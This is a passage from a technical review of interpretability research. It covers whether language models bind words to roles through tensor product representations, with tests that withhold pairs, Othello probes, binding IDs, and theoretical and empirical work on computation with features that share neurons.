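- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, an edit can move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth, so that it describes the librarian. The two edits differ grammatically, because the librarian is the object in one sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the other. If the edits changed only word order, each should also work on the other sentence. In the present-tense task, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. With relative clauses, the edits were less specific to their own sentences, and in the worst case the wrong edit worked 39% of the time in one direction and 61% in the other.

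These experiments are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses information about which words fill which roles, and that this information combines additively. They do not show that each direction factors into a word vector and a role vector. Subtracting "spy-as-subject" and adding "astronaut-as-subject" requires only that each word-role pair has a direction, which would also be true if each pair were a single atomic feature.

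### Predicting pairs that the fit has not seen

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two artificial encoders whose structure they knew. One computed the vector for each filler-role pair from random filler and role vectors, while the other assigned each pair its own random vector. Decoders trained on either encoder copied lists almost perfectly, and DISCOVER fitted both encoders well.

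The difference between the encoders appeared when the researchers withheld some pairs from DISCOVER's training data. Suppose the data never includes the letter C in third place. If the code is factored, DISCOVER can learn the vector for C from other positions and the vector for third place from other letters, then compute the missing direction. It can't do this if the directions are unrelated. As expected, DISCOVER predicted the withheld pairs for the factored encoder and failed completely on those for the encoder with unrelated directions.

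DISCOVER can itself act as a list of unrelated directions. If the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles, each filler-role pair can have its own column in W. DISCOVER may then fit familiar pairs very well but give meaningless results for new ones. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty that pushes unneeded dimensions of the filler and role vectors towards zero.

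In preliminary tests on three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on inputs with five new pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. The penalty affects only DISCOVER, so it cannot make a language model's vectors agree with predictions about pairs that DISCOVER has never seen. Where the researchers tuned the penalty's strength, they used different withheld pairs from those in the final test.

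The final test used a strict baseline of 1/n! for n new pairs. Suppose a list of six letters contains three new pairs. Even with unrelated directions, DISCOVER might place the three familiar letters correctly and identify the other three without their positions. There are 3! = 6 ways to put those letters into the three empty places, so guessing succeeds one time in six.

| New pairs in the input | Baseline |
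|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

A single new pair therefore provides no evidence by this standard, and inputs with many new pairs are the most informative. On these inputs, eleven of the twelve combinations of letter task and network type averaged well above the baseline. All seven language models also averaged well above it at their middle layers, though some were at or below it in their first layer. GPT-OSS passed on five of its six tasks.

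In the preliminary tests, DISCOVER reached only 43% on arithmetic problems with two new pairs, below the 50% baseline, but between 94% and 100% on the other five tasks. One possible reason is that the test withheld three digits from each position, which left few others to learn from. Another is that GPT-OSS represents numbers in a way that depends on their place in the calculation. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

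The results for the other tasks are the best evidence so far against atomic pair features in language models. If the directions for different pairs were unrelated, DISCOVER could not have predicted the missing ones. McCoy and colleagues allow that a network may have some atomic features as well as factored ones.

However, the researchers withheld the pairs only from DISCOVER, and the networks under study had been trained on data that included them. The test therefore shows that the learned directions form a regular pattern, but not that a network can use the pattern to represent a combination absent from its training data. Earlier research suggests that networks are often bad at this. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object.

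McCoy and colleagues use a table of word vectors to explain how both findings could be true. Training may arrange the vectors so that "king" − "man" + "woman" is close to "queen". But if "queen" never appears in the training text, nothing moves its vector to the right place. A network could likewise learn each role-filler pair from its training data and still end up with directions that factor into role and filler. These experiments therefore do not show that a network that has learned "zebras-as-agent" can represent "zebras-as-patient" without training on it.

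### Four methods from one tensor product

Researchers have several standard methods for studying the inside of networks, and each seems to find a different kind of structure. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive four of these methods from a fitted tensor product. They used small recurrent networks, three language models and three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. They gave the larger models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs.

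The first method is the analogy, which adds and subtracts vectors as in the example of "king" and "queen". For lists of numbers, an analogy looks like this:

(2 1 7) − (3 1 0) + (3 5 0) ≈ (2 5 7).

In a tensor product representation (TPR), if two sequences differ only in whether 1 or 5 is in second place, subtracting one vector from the other cancels everything except that change. Making the same change in another sequence should therefore produce the same difference. The recurrent networks' vectors obeyed such analogies 99.2% of the time.

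The second method is the linear probe, a readout that researchers train to recognise a property, such as which noun is the subject. Zhang and McCoy constructed probes without this training. They approximately reversed W, unbound the subject role with its dual vector, and compared the result with all the filler vectors. For EmbeddingGemma, the constructed probe identified the subject 100% of the time, against 99.8% for a trained one. For ModernBERT, the constructed probe did worse, at 89.6% against 99.3%. Constructed probes also tended to fail where trained ones did. For example, in one recurrent network that reversed lists, both found the first number less than 60% of the time.

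The third method is the SAE. The researchers gave it one feature for each word-role pair, for a total of 77 + 77 + 5 = 159, and calculated all its weights from the tensor product. The table compares how much of the variance in each model's vectors each description explains.

| Model | Tensor product | SAE trained as usual | SAE built from the tensor product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 94% | 98% | 93% |
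| EmbeddingGemma | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 97% | 99% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 99% | 98% |

In the three language models (the last three rows), the SAE built from the tensor product accounts for far more of the variance than the tensor product does. This is because the tensor product predicts the vector from three words, while the SAE receives the vector itself and can reproduce variation that the words do not determine. The lower figures in the first column are therefore a better measure of how much the role-filler description explains.

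The fourth method is activation patching, in which researchers copy a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another. If they copy a vector from a sentence about a linguist into the run on the same sentence about an actor, the model may continue as if it had read "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the change to the vector by binding the difference between the two filler vectors to the subject role. The effects matched those of ordinary patching almost exactly across layers and tokens, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models.

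One equation can produce the results of all four methods, but atomic pair features could produce them too. The analogy needs only summation, the SAE needs one direction for each pair, and patching needs the difference between two such directions. The probes' fit could also give every pair an unrelated direction, even though it used the same filler vectors for subjects and objects, because the filler vectors had at least 128 dimensions for 82 words and the role vectors had four for three roles.

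Zhang and McCoy also withheld some pairs. In the recurrent networks, the substitutes still gave the right output 94% of the time on average. Each test list contained at least one new pair, but if the other numbers were random, nearly 90% of the lists contained only one, and the strict baseline for those lists is 100%. The embedding models provide better evidence, because the share of variance explained fell only from 97.3% to 95.1% on sentences with new pairs. A badly wrong vector for one of only three words should have lowered it much more.

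### Squares and colours in Othello

The small network trained on Othello games is a convenient test case because researchers already knew that linear readouts can recover the board from its activations. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether these readouts have parts in common. Each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece, so there are 192 combinations of square and content, each with its own readout direction.

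The researchers trained a new probe that treats squares as roles and their contents as fillers. It learns a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three contents, and a shared map from the network's activations to a matrix that binds squares to contents. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for contents, the probe was 99% accurate, like the separate readouts. It used 56,582 parameters, about 58% of the 98,304 in the separate readouts.

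Much of this saving comes from removing redundancy rather than from binding. Each square has exactly one of three contents, so only the differences between its three readouts matter, and two directions are enough to represent them. Separate readouts therefore need only 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 numbers. The tensor product probe needs about 14% fewer than that, and only this reduction comes from the factoring itself.

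Lee and colleagues also compared their probe with a general compression method, which keeps the combinations of directions that account for most of the readouts. At the same size as the probe, the compressed readouts were 85% accurate, and they needed about 1.5 times as many numbers to reach 99%. This suggests that the square-and-content structure is a good description, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers trained their probe to be accurate, whereas the general method compressed finished readouts.

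The most revealing control replaced the network's activations with an artificial code, in which each of the 192 combinations had a random vector and a board was the sum of 64 of these vectors. The vectors are atomic pair features by construction, yet the tensor product probe also reached 99% accuracy on this code. Its high accuracy on the Othello network is therefore not evidence that the network's own directions factor into roles and fillers.

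The two codes did differ in their geometry. The researchers used R² to measure how well the number of rows and columns between two squares predicts the similarity of their vectors, with 1 meaning perfect prediction.

| Source of the square vectors | R² |
|---|---|
| Othello network | 0.54 |
| Random vector for each combination | 0.24 |
| Boards with random, independent contents | 0.03 |

Random vectors score 0.24, so the patterns in real games can create some of this geometry by themselves, but the network's score is more than twice as high. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were true neighbours on the board. The network's directions for different squares are therefore related to some degree.

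The Othello probe result is weaker evidence for binding than a test with withheld pairs would be. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, networks gave related directions to words that occur together. The Othello network could do the same for the contents of neighbouring squares, which are often related, without a shared code for "opponent's piece". A more direct test would fit the probe without examples of an opponent's piece on certain squares, then check whether it recognises one there.

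Changing the network's activations did not settle the question either. Edits based on the tensor product made the network predict the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors, but so did edits based on the separate readouts. Lee and colleagues claim only that the readout directions can be given a factored description, not that the network natively represents the board as a TPR.

### Labels and cells

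A network can also bind items without multiplying their vectors. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models attach matching labels, called binding IDs, to items that belong together. For a red triangle and a blue square, the model would add one label to the vectors for "red" and "triangle" and another to the vectors for "blue" and "square". To find the triangle's colour, it would look for a colour with the same label.

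Labels work as long as each item has its own vector. If the network added all four labelled vectors together, the sum would contain both colours, both shapes and both labels, but it would not preserve which ones belonged together. These labels therefore cannot explain how the vector for a full stop preserves the order of a whole sentence. They may well explain how a model keeps track of people and objects over a longer text, where every name has its own token.

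DISCOVER cannot always distinguish labels from tensor products. Suppose that the filler and role vectors each have an extra entry that is always 1. Their tensor product then contains f and r as well as the products of their entries, and W can discard the products and return f + r. So when a vector holds only one pair, adding a label is a special case of the formula that DISCOVER fits, and an encoding that does this would also pass the test with withheld pairs. This applies to the ordinary transformers in the letter experiments, which have a separate vector for each letter. The networks that had to compress a list into one vector are better evidence for multiplication.

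DISCOVER also cannot distinguish a full tensor product from compressed versions of it, such as Plate's circular convolution, because they fit the same formula. McCoy and colleagues therefore regard their results as evidence for this whole family of representations.

A network might also use a cell-based code, which works like a table. Each row stands for an entity and each column for a relation, such as "lives in" or "works as", and the network stores an attribute in the cell where they meet. This resembles a TPR in which the cells are roles. Here too, the direction for a cell might be factored, combining a vector for its row with a vector for its column, or atomic, unrelated to the direction for any other cell.

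The experiments on GPT-OSS do not settle this question. Each role in the best scheme specifies two positions, but DISCOVER learns a separate vector for every combination of positions. For the task of turning sentences into the passive, it learned 1,130 vectors. The fit therefore separates words from roles but does not break each role into its two positions.

People also supplied the roles in all three studies, although Paul Soulos and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a version of DISCOVER can learn a recurrent network's roles by itself. Researchers would probably need such a method for ordinary text, where nobody can list the roles in advance.

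### Structure and packing in the same network

A factored code can, but need not, have many more pair directions than dimensions. Most of these experiments tested for structure in networks with enough dimensions to give every pair its own. In the table, the number of possible pairs depends on the role scheme, and the last column shows whether the researchers withheld pairs from the fit.

| Experiment | Possible pairs | Dimensions | Pairs withheld |
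|---|---|---|---|
| Letter lists | 26 × 21 = 546 | 64 | yes |
| Lists of three to five nouns | 300 × 12 = 3,600 | 1,600 to 5,376 | no |
| Lists of exactly five nouns | 300 × 5 = 1,500 | 1,600 to 5,376 | yes |
| Longer sentences with varied grammar | more than 6,000 | 1,600 to 5,376 | no |
| "The actor will see the chef" | 159 | 2,880 in GPT-OSS | only in embedding models |
| Othello | 192 | 512 | no |

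The Othello network and the short sentences cannot show how binding works when role-filler pairs outnumber dimensions, because their pairs could all have orthogonal directions. The noun lists have 3,600 pairs, which is more than the number of dimensions in only two of the seven language models, GPT-2-XL and GPT-OSS. When McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs, they used only lists of five nouns, which gave 1,500 pairs, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the seven models.

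The longer sentences have more pairs than any of the seven models has dimensions. Their grammar allows nouns in more than 80 bidirectional positions, and 80 nouns in 80 positions already make 6,400 pairs. But no pairs were withheld, so the good fit for these sentences is compatible with the pairs having unrelated directions.

For the tasks on GPT-OSS, the number of role-filler pairs depends on which ones are counted as separate. With 1,130 roles, an average of three possible words per role would give 3,390 pairs, more than the model's 2,880 dimensions. However, the vector for any one token uses only the roles that name that token's position. The same word might also have much the same direction in the vectors of two different tokens, and counting it twice would then overstate how tightly the pairs are packed.

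The letter lists are the clearest test of structure and packing together. There are more than eight possible role-filler pairs per dimension, and each list contains at most six, so the code meets the sparsity condition. Even a network that used only left-to-right positions would have 156 pairs in 64 dimensions. For the networks that put the whole list into one vector, DISCOVER's predictions in the preliminary tests were 88% to 100% accurate on lists with two new pairs, against a baseline of 50%. Small networks can therefore learn directions that are both packed and factored. Researchers have good evidence of factored directions in large language models, but they have yet to withhold pairs when the possible pairs in a single vector clearly outnumber its dimensions.

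## Computing with features that share dimensions

Storing features in shared dimensions helps a network only if later layers can compute with them. Claim (e) is that networks do this without first separating the features, so that a small network behaves like a noisy version of a much larger and sparser one. To do this, a layer must compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, which *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) calls compressed computation. The layer must also take its inputs from features that already share dimensions, and the paper reserves the name "computation in superposition" for that. Other researchers use the name more loosely, and most experiments on trained networks have tested only compressed computation.

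### Absolute values from shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature. A feature is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. The network has one hidden layer:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network trained on three features with six neurons learned this solution. The same solution for 100 features would need 200 neurons, but the networks trained on 100 features had only 40. Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, neurons served several features each, and the network approximated more absolute values than it had neurons.

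Suppose one neuron handles feature a when a is positive and feature b when b is negative. With equal weights, it would compute ReLU(a − b) and add the result to both outputs, so each feature would create a false signal of full strength on the other's output. In the circuit that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the neuron instead computed ReLU(2a − ½b), with an output weight of ½ for a and 2 for b.

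| Input | Neuron | Added to the output for a | Added to the output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| a = 0, b = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

The error is now very small in the output for a and large in the output for b. Another neuron corrects the large error. It responds when a is positive and has a strongly negative weight on the output for b. If it subtracts 5 when a = 1, the total is −1, which the final ReLU turns into zero.

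The circuit fails when both features are active. With a = 1 and b = −1, the shared neuron adds 5 to the output for b and the inhibiting neuron removes all 5, although the correct output is 1. As with storage, sharing is worthwhile only if the features are rarely active together.

Elhage and colleagues could not measure how much extra computation sharing dimensions provides, because making the features sparser changes the task and the losses are then not comparable. Each input and output also has its own unit, and only the hidden layer has too few units, so the experiment is an example of compressed computation. Shi and colleagues add that it establishes the mechanism only for the small networks that Elhage's group inspected.

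### All pairs from random groups

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) chose a harder task and designed the weights themselves. The input has n features, each 0 or 1, with at most k active. A linear readout must be able to recover the AND of every pair of features from the layer's output. One neuron can compute one AND, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

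One construction connects each neuron to a random group of features, with a weight of 1 for each connection and a bias of −1. A neuron therefore stays at zero unless at least two features in its group are active. To read "A and B", one averages the outputs of all the neurons whose groups contain both features.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, and each neuron connects to any given feature with probability 0.05. Each neuron then connects to about 50 features, and any two features share about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons. The average readings for "A and B" are as follows.

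| Active features | Reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1.05 |
| A and C | 0.05 |
| C and D | 0.0025 |
| A | 0 |

When A and C are active, only the neurons also connected to C give a false signal, about one in twenty of the 25. Random groups work because no third feature is connected to many of a pair's neurons. In the general proof, the connection probability is about 1/√m for a layer of m neurons, and the error is at most of order k²/√m, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of neurons needed for a given accuracy therefore hardly depends on the number of features.

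The readout resembles that of DCPS, where an observer checked what share of a triple's randomly chosen units were on. But DCPS received each triple already combined, whereas these neurons compute the combination from separate features.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer also makes every AND readable when its weights are random rather than designed. To compute "A and B", the readout adds the activations of neurons to which A and B connect with the same sign and subtracts the activations of those to which they connect with opposite signs. A probe can therefore find "A and B" in a network that never uses that combination. This is another reason not to treat a successful probe, or a feature from an SAE, as evidence that a network uses what it detects.

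### Packed inputs and error correction

So far, each input feature has had its own unit. If the features are packed, the layer instead receives h = Dx. Multiplying h by Dᵀ approximately recovers every feature, and multiplying the result by the connection matrix W forms the random groups. A network can merge these two steps into one m × m matrix, WDᵀ. It then computes "without unpacking" in the exact sense that no layer ever holds n separate values.

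Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Each neuron reads about n/√m features, and an active feature outside that group has a dot product of about 1/√m with each of them, with random signs. In a rough calculation, this adds noise of about √(n/m^1.5) to the neuron's input. The noise is small only if n is less than m^1.5 or, equivalently, if m is greater than n^(2/3). Ignoring logarithms and constants, 10,000 neurons could handle a million features. Hänni and colleagues also give a smaller width, about √n, for a single step.

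In a deep network, errors from one step enter the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. It takes packed features with interference of up to about 1/√m, where m is the network's width, and returns the same features with much less interference. This is possible because the true values are only 0 and 1, so a reading of 0.1 must be a noisy 0. The resulting network can emulate a circuit that has about m^1.5 features at each stage, using twice as many layers as the circuit. It succeeds on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which few features are active at every stage.

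The clean-up memory of vector symbolic architectures does a similar job but has to store far more numbers. It needs ten billion numbers for a million symbols in 10,000 dimensions, compared with 100 million for a weight matrix of the same width.

These guarantees apply to very sparse features. The full formula gives a width of about n^(2/3)k², which is a million neurons for a million features with ten active, so packing saves no neurons. The SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, of which up to 300 were active on a token, are far outside this range. A trained network may do better, but the proof doesn't show that it can. The features also have to be binary. If their strengths vary continuously, a reading of 0.1 may be correct, and a layer that rounds it to zero destroys information.

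### How many features a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds on network size that hold for any design. The argument is simplest for a layer that must reorder n packed features. There are n! possible orders, and each requires different weights, so for almost all orders the weights must contain about log₂(n!) bits. For a million features, that is 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, the layer needs 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix about 1,520 neurons wide.

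The same reasoning applies to a chosen list of n ANDs. In both cases, the weights need on the order of n log n bits, and the layer needs on the order of √(n log n) neurons. These requirements hold even if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs, below one half. A layer of m neurons can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features of this kind, although it can store exponentially many.

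Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach the limit. Each output gets its own random set of neurons, and the weights send both of its inputs to that set. A bias of −1 leaves a positive signal only if both inputs are active. This works well when each input is used by few outputs, and Adler and Shavit use different codes for the other inputs. The networks make no errors when at most two inputs are active. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the required width by a factor that includes 2^k.

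| Task for n features | Width, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Store them, with few active | log n |
| Emulate a deep circuit with n features per stage (Hänni and colleagues) | n^(2/3), times logarithms |
| Compute n chosen ANDs exactly (Adler and Shavit) | √n log n |
| Lower limit for n chosen ANDs | √(n log n) |

Making all pairs readable does not break this limit, even though 10,000 neurons were enough for 499,500 pairs, with room for many more. In that task the readout selects the pair, so the layer doesn't have to, and the readout's weights don't count toward the limit. Adler and Shavit require the layer to output a particular list of results, packed in a form the next layer can use, so the layer's own weights have to encode the list. Shi and colleagues also distinguish representing outputs from computing the requested ones, and add that the difference between exact and approximate readouts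 does not by itself explain why the published bounds disagree.

### What training finds

Newgas trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, with three active at a time and 1,000 neurons. Training found a dense circuit instead of the sparse random groups. Each neuron read every feature, with a weight of roughly 0.1 or −0.25 chosen as if at random. For any pair, the neurons fall into four classes according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features active, their activations are:

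| Active | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over hundreds of neurons. Hänni and colleagues used the same rule for random weights, adding same-sign neurons and subtracting the rest. Newgas estimates that the error variance is of order k²/m, compared with roughly k/√m for the sparse groups, so the dense circuit is better when few features are active. With about ten or more active features, training began to settle on cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

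Researchers have disagreed more about another small network, which Dan Braun and colleagues presented in 2025. It had 50 neurons and seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its success to a side effect of the design. The model placed the features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and added its input to its output. Because the directions overlapped slightly, features leaked into one another's outputs, and the neurons' real target became ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks.

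The neurons could lower the loss by fitting Mx instead of computing more ReLUs. Without M, the model no longer outperformed a network that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. A model trained with M lost its advantage immediately when the researchers continued training it without M. This is convincing evidence against the original interpretation, although Bhagat and colleagues did not fully determine how the model works.

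Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version of the network that does share its neurons. They removed the leaks and changed only how the loss counts errors. With squared errors, the network still computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the others. With fourth powers, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the network that ignores half. An error of 0.5 counts 25 times as much as an error of 0.1 when squared, but 625 times as much when raised to the fourth power, so a few large errors add much more to the loss than many small ones.

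In this network, each feature activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity onto the neurons of a second feature that uses the same number of neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature. The code resembles the random groups of Hänni and colleagues, though the task is different.

The network shares its neurons, but each input has its own unit, so this is again compressed computation in Newgas's sense. The result also depends on the loss. The absolute-value network shared neurons even when trained on squared error, perhaps because it had biases and a final ReLU to remove negative interference. These experiments can't settle what happens in language models, because language models train on neither loss.

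### Signs of error correction in language models

If language models compute over many layers on features that share dimensions, they should contain something like error correction. It would have to suppress small random disturbances but let real features through. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this by disturbing the residual stream in an early layer and measuring the effect near the end of the model.

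Disturbances had little effect until they reached a certain size. The researchers compared this threshold for single candidate features and for mixtures of two. They obtained most of their candidates by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The exponent summarising the comparison is 2 if only the overall size of the disturbance matters, and higher if a mixture has to be larger than a pure feature to have the same effect. With an exponent of 2, the model could not favour more directions than it has dimensions.

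The median exponent was 2.3 for these candidates in Gemma 2 9B, and between 1.97 and 2.02 for three kinds of control direction. Values were also above 2 in five other models. An exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure feature, so the effect is consistent but small. The effect may be stronger than these measurements show, because the candidates may not match the true features exactly. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

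This is the most direct evidence so far that language models contain the mechanism that sets the m^1.5 scale. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also makes this connection. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that models might have learned to resist disturbances for other reasons, or might push activations back towards a curved surface on which they normally lie. The main test also used only 33 directions, far fewer than the model has dimensions, so it supports the claim that the model treats some features specially, but not that it computes on more features than it has dimensions.

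### One matrix for every sentence

Smolensky's tensor products offer another way to compute on a vector without taking it apart. Because the roles are separate from the fillers, one linear map can change the structure of a whole sentence. Suppose that agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0.6, 0.8), as before. The matrix for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To exchange the roles, we need a matrix S that turns the agent vector into the patient vector and the patient vector into the agent vector. These two conditions determine S completely:

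S has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

Multiplying the sentence's matrix by S from the right gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), which represent "dogs chase cats". Like Smolensky's matrix for extracting a subtree, S acts only on the roles, so the exchange is exact however much the words' vectors overlap. If a network stores the tensor product through an invertible map W, it can make the exchange by applying the inverse of W, then S, then W, which combine into one linear step.

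This example shows how a factored code can simplify computation. Swapping agent and patient for 50,000 words rearranges 100,000 features, one for each pairing of a word with a role. If the features' directions were unrelated, no linear map in 4,096 dimensions could do this exactly, and a network would need nonlinear steps to remove the interference, as in Adler and Shavit's networks. Their lower bound applies to almost all rearrangements, but this one is regular enough to be described by four numbers.

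A linear map applies the same transformation to every input, so it cannot compute an AND or exchange the roles only when the sentence is passive. McCoy and colleagues moved words between roles in GPT-OSS, but they calculated a separate change for each word, so their edits do not show whether the model uses one map for all words.

### In-context learning as copying between roles

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) combines such maps with attention, which can select among options. It studies prompts that contain one example of a pattern and a new case to complete. The example might turn "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)". The right answer for "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" is then "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)".

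They wrote a program of if-then rules for this task and compiled it into the weights of a modified transformer. Each token's vector is a tensor product representation in which the roles are variables, such as "position", "symbol" and "field" (the part of the pattern the token belongs to), and the fillers are their values. The first rules divide the prompt into fields and match the fields of the new case with those of the example. Other rules write the answer by copying words from a field until it ends, finding which field comes next in the example's answer, and continuing from the start of that field in the new case.

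Each rule becomes one layer of attention. For example, to find the preceding token, a token's query is its own position minus one, and the other tokens' keys are their positions. Attention then copies the matching token's symbol into the first token's "previous symbol" role. Queries, keys and values are all computed by linear maps, plus a constant, that take a filler from one role and bind it to another, much as S does. The matching is nonlinear and determines where the information comes from.

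Smolensky and colleagues proved that programs of this kind can compute anything a computer can. They stress that their proof covers what such a network can compute, not what training would produce. Unlike ordinary transformers, theirs has no MLPs, attends to exactly one token at a time, and passes its whole state from one generated word to the next. In the compiled version, every possible value of every variable has its own unit, so the computation is structured but no features share dimensions. The networks of Hänni and colleagues do compute on features that share dimensions, but without roles.

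### Computing on patterns before 2022

Computing on distributed codes was common in the 1980s. Pattern associators stored many pairs of activity patterns in a single set of connections, which turned one pattern of a pair into the other. DCPS applied rules to several facts at once, with the facts stored over the same units. Hinton and colleagues' formula for their word network already related errors to the number of active units and the density of meanings. In Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model, the components compete through a nonlinear computation that finds their strengths, but the theory doesn't specify what later neurons do with those strengths.

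The formula for the word network covers only one word at a time and a single step. Hänni and colleagues, and Adler and Shavit, calculated how many neurons a network needs when several features are active together, the functions are nonlinear, and the results have to stay packed and accurate enough for the next layer. Adler and Shavit note close links to the study of Boolean circuits with threshold gates, so some of the mathematical tools already existed. The results on how neurons, sparsity and error trade off in this kind of computation are new, including the finding that a layer can store exponentially many features but compute only about as many as it has weights.
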